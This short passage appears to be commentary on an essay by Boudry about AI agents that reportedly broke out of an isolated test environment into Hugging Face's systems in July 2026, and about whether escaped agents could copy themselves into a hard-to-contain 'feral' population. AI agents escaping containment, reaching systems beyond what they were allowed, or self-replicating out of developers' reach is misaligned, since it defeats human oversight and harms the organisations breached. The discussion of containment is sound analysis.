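In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident undermines the assumption that AI systems stay where developers put them. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay saw it as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. But a breakout would start evolution only if the agents left altered copies that went on copying themselves, just as escaped animals must breed to found a feral population.

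Nobody knows how well people could contain such a population. Boudry expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he thinks obedient AI systems would help to hunt down the feral ones. Some computer viruses rewrite parts of their own code, but people still design the new ones. A population of AI agents that could write its own improvements would be harder to contain, and past experience with computer viruses is little help in estimating how much harder.
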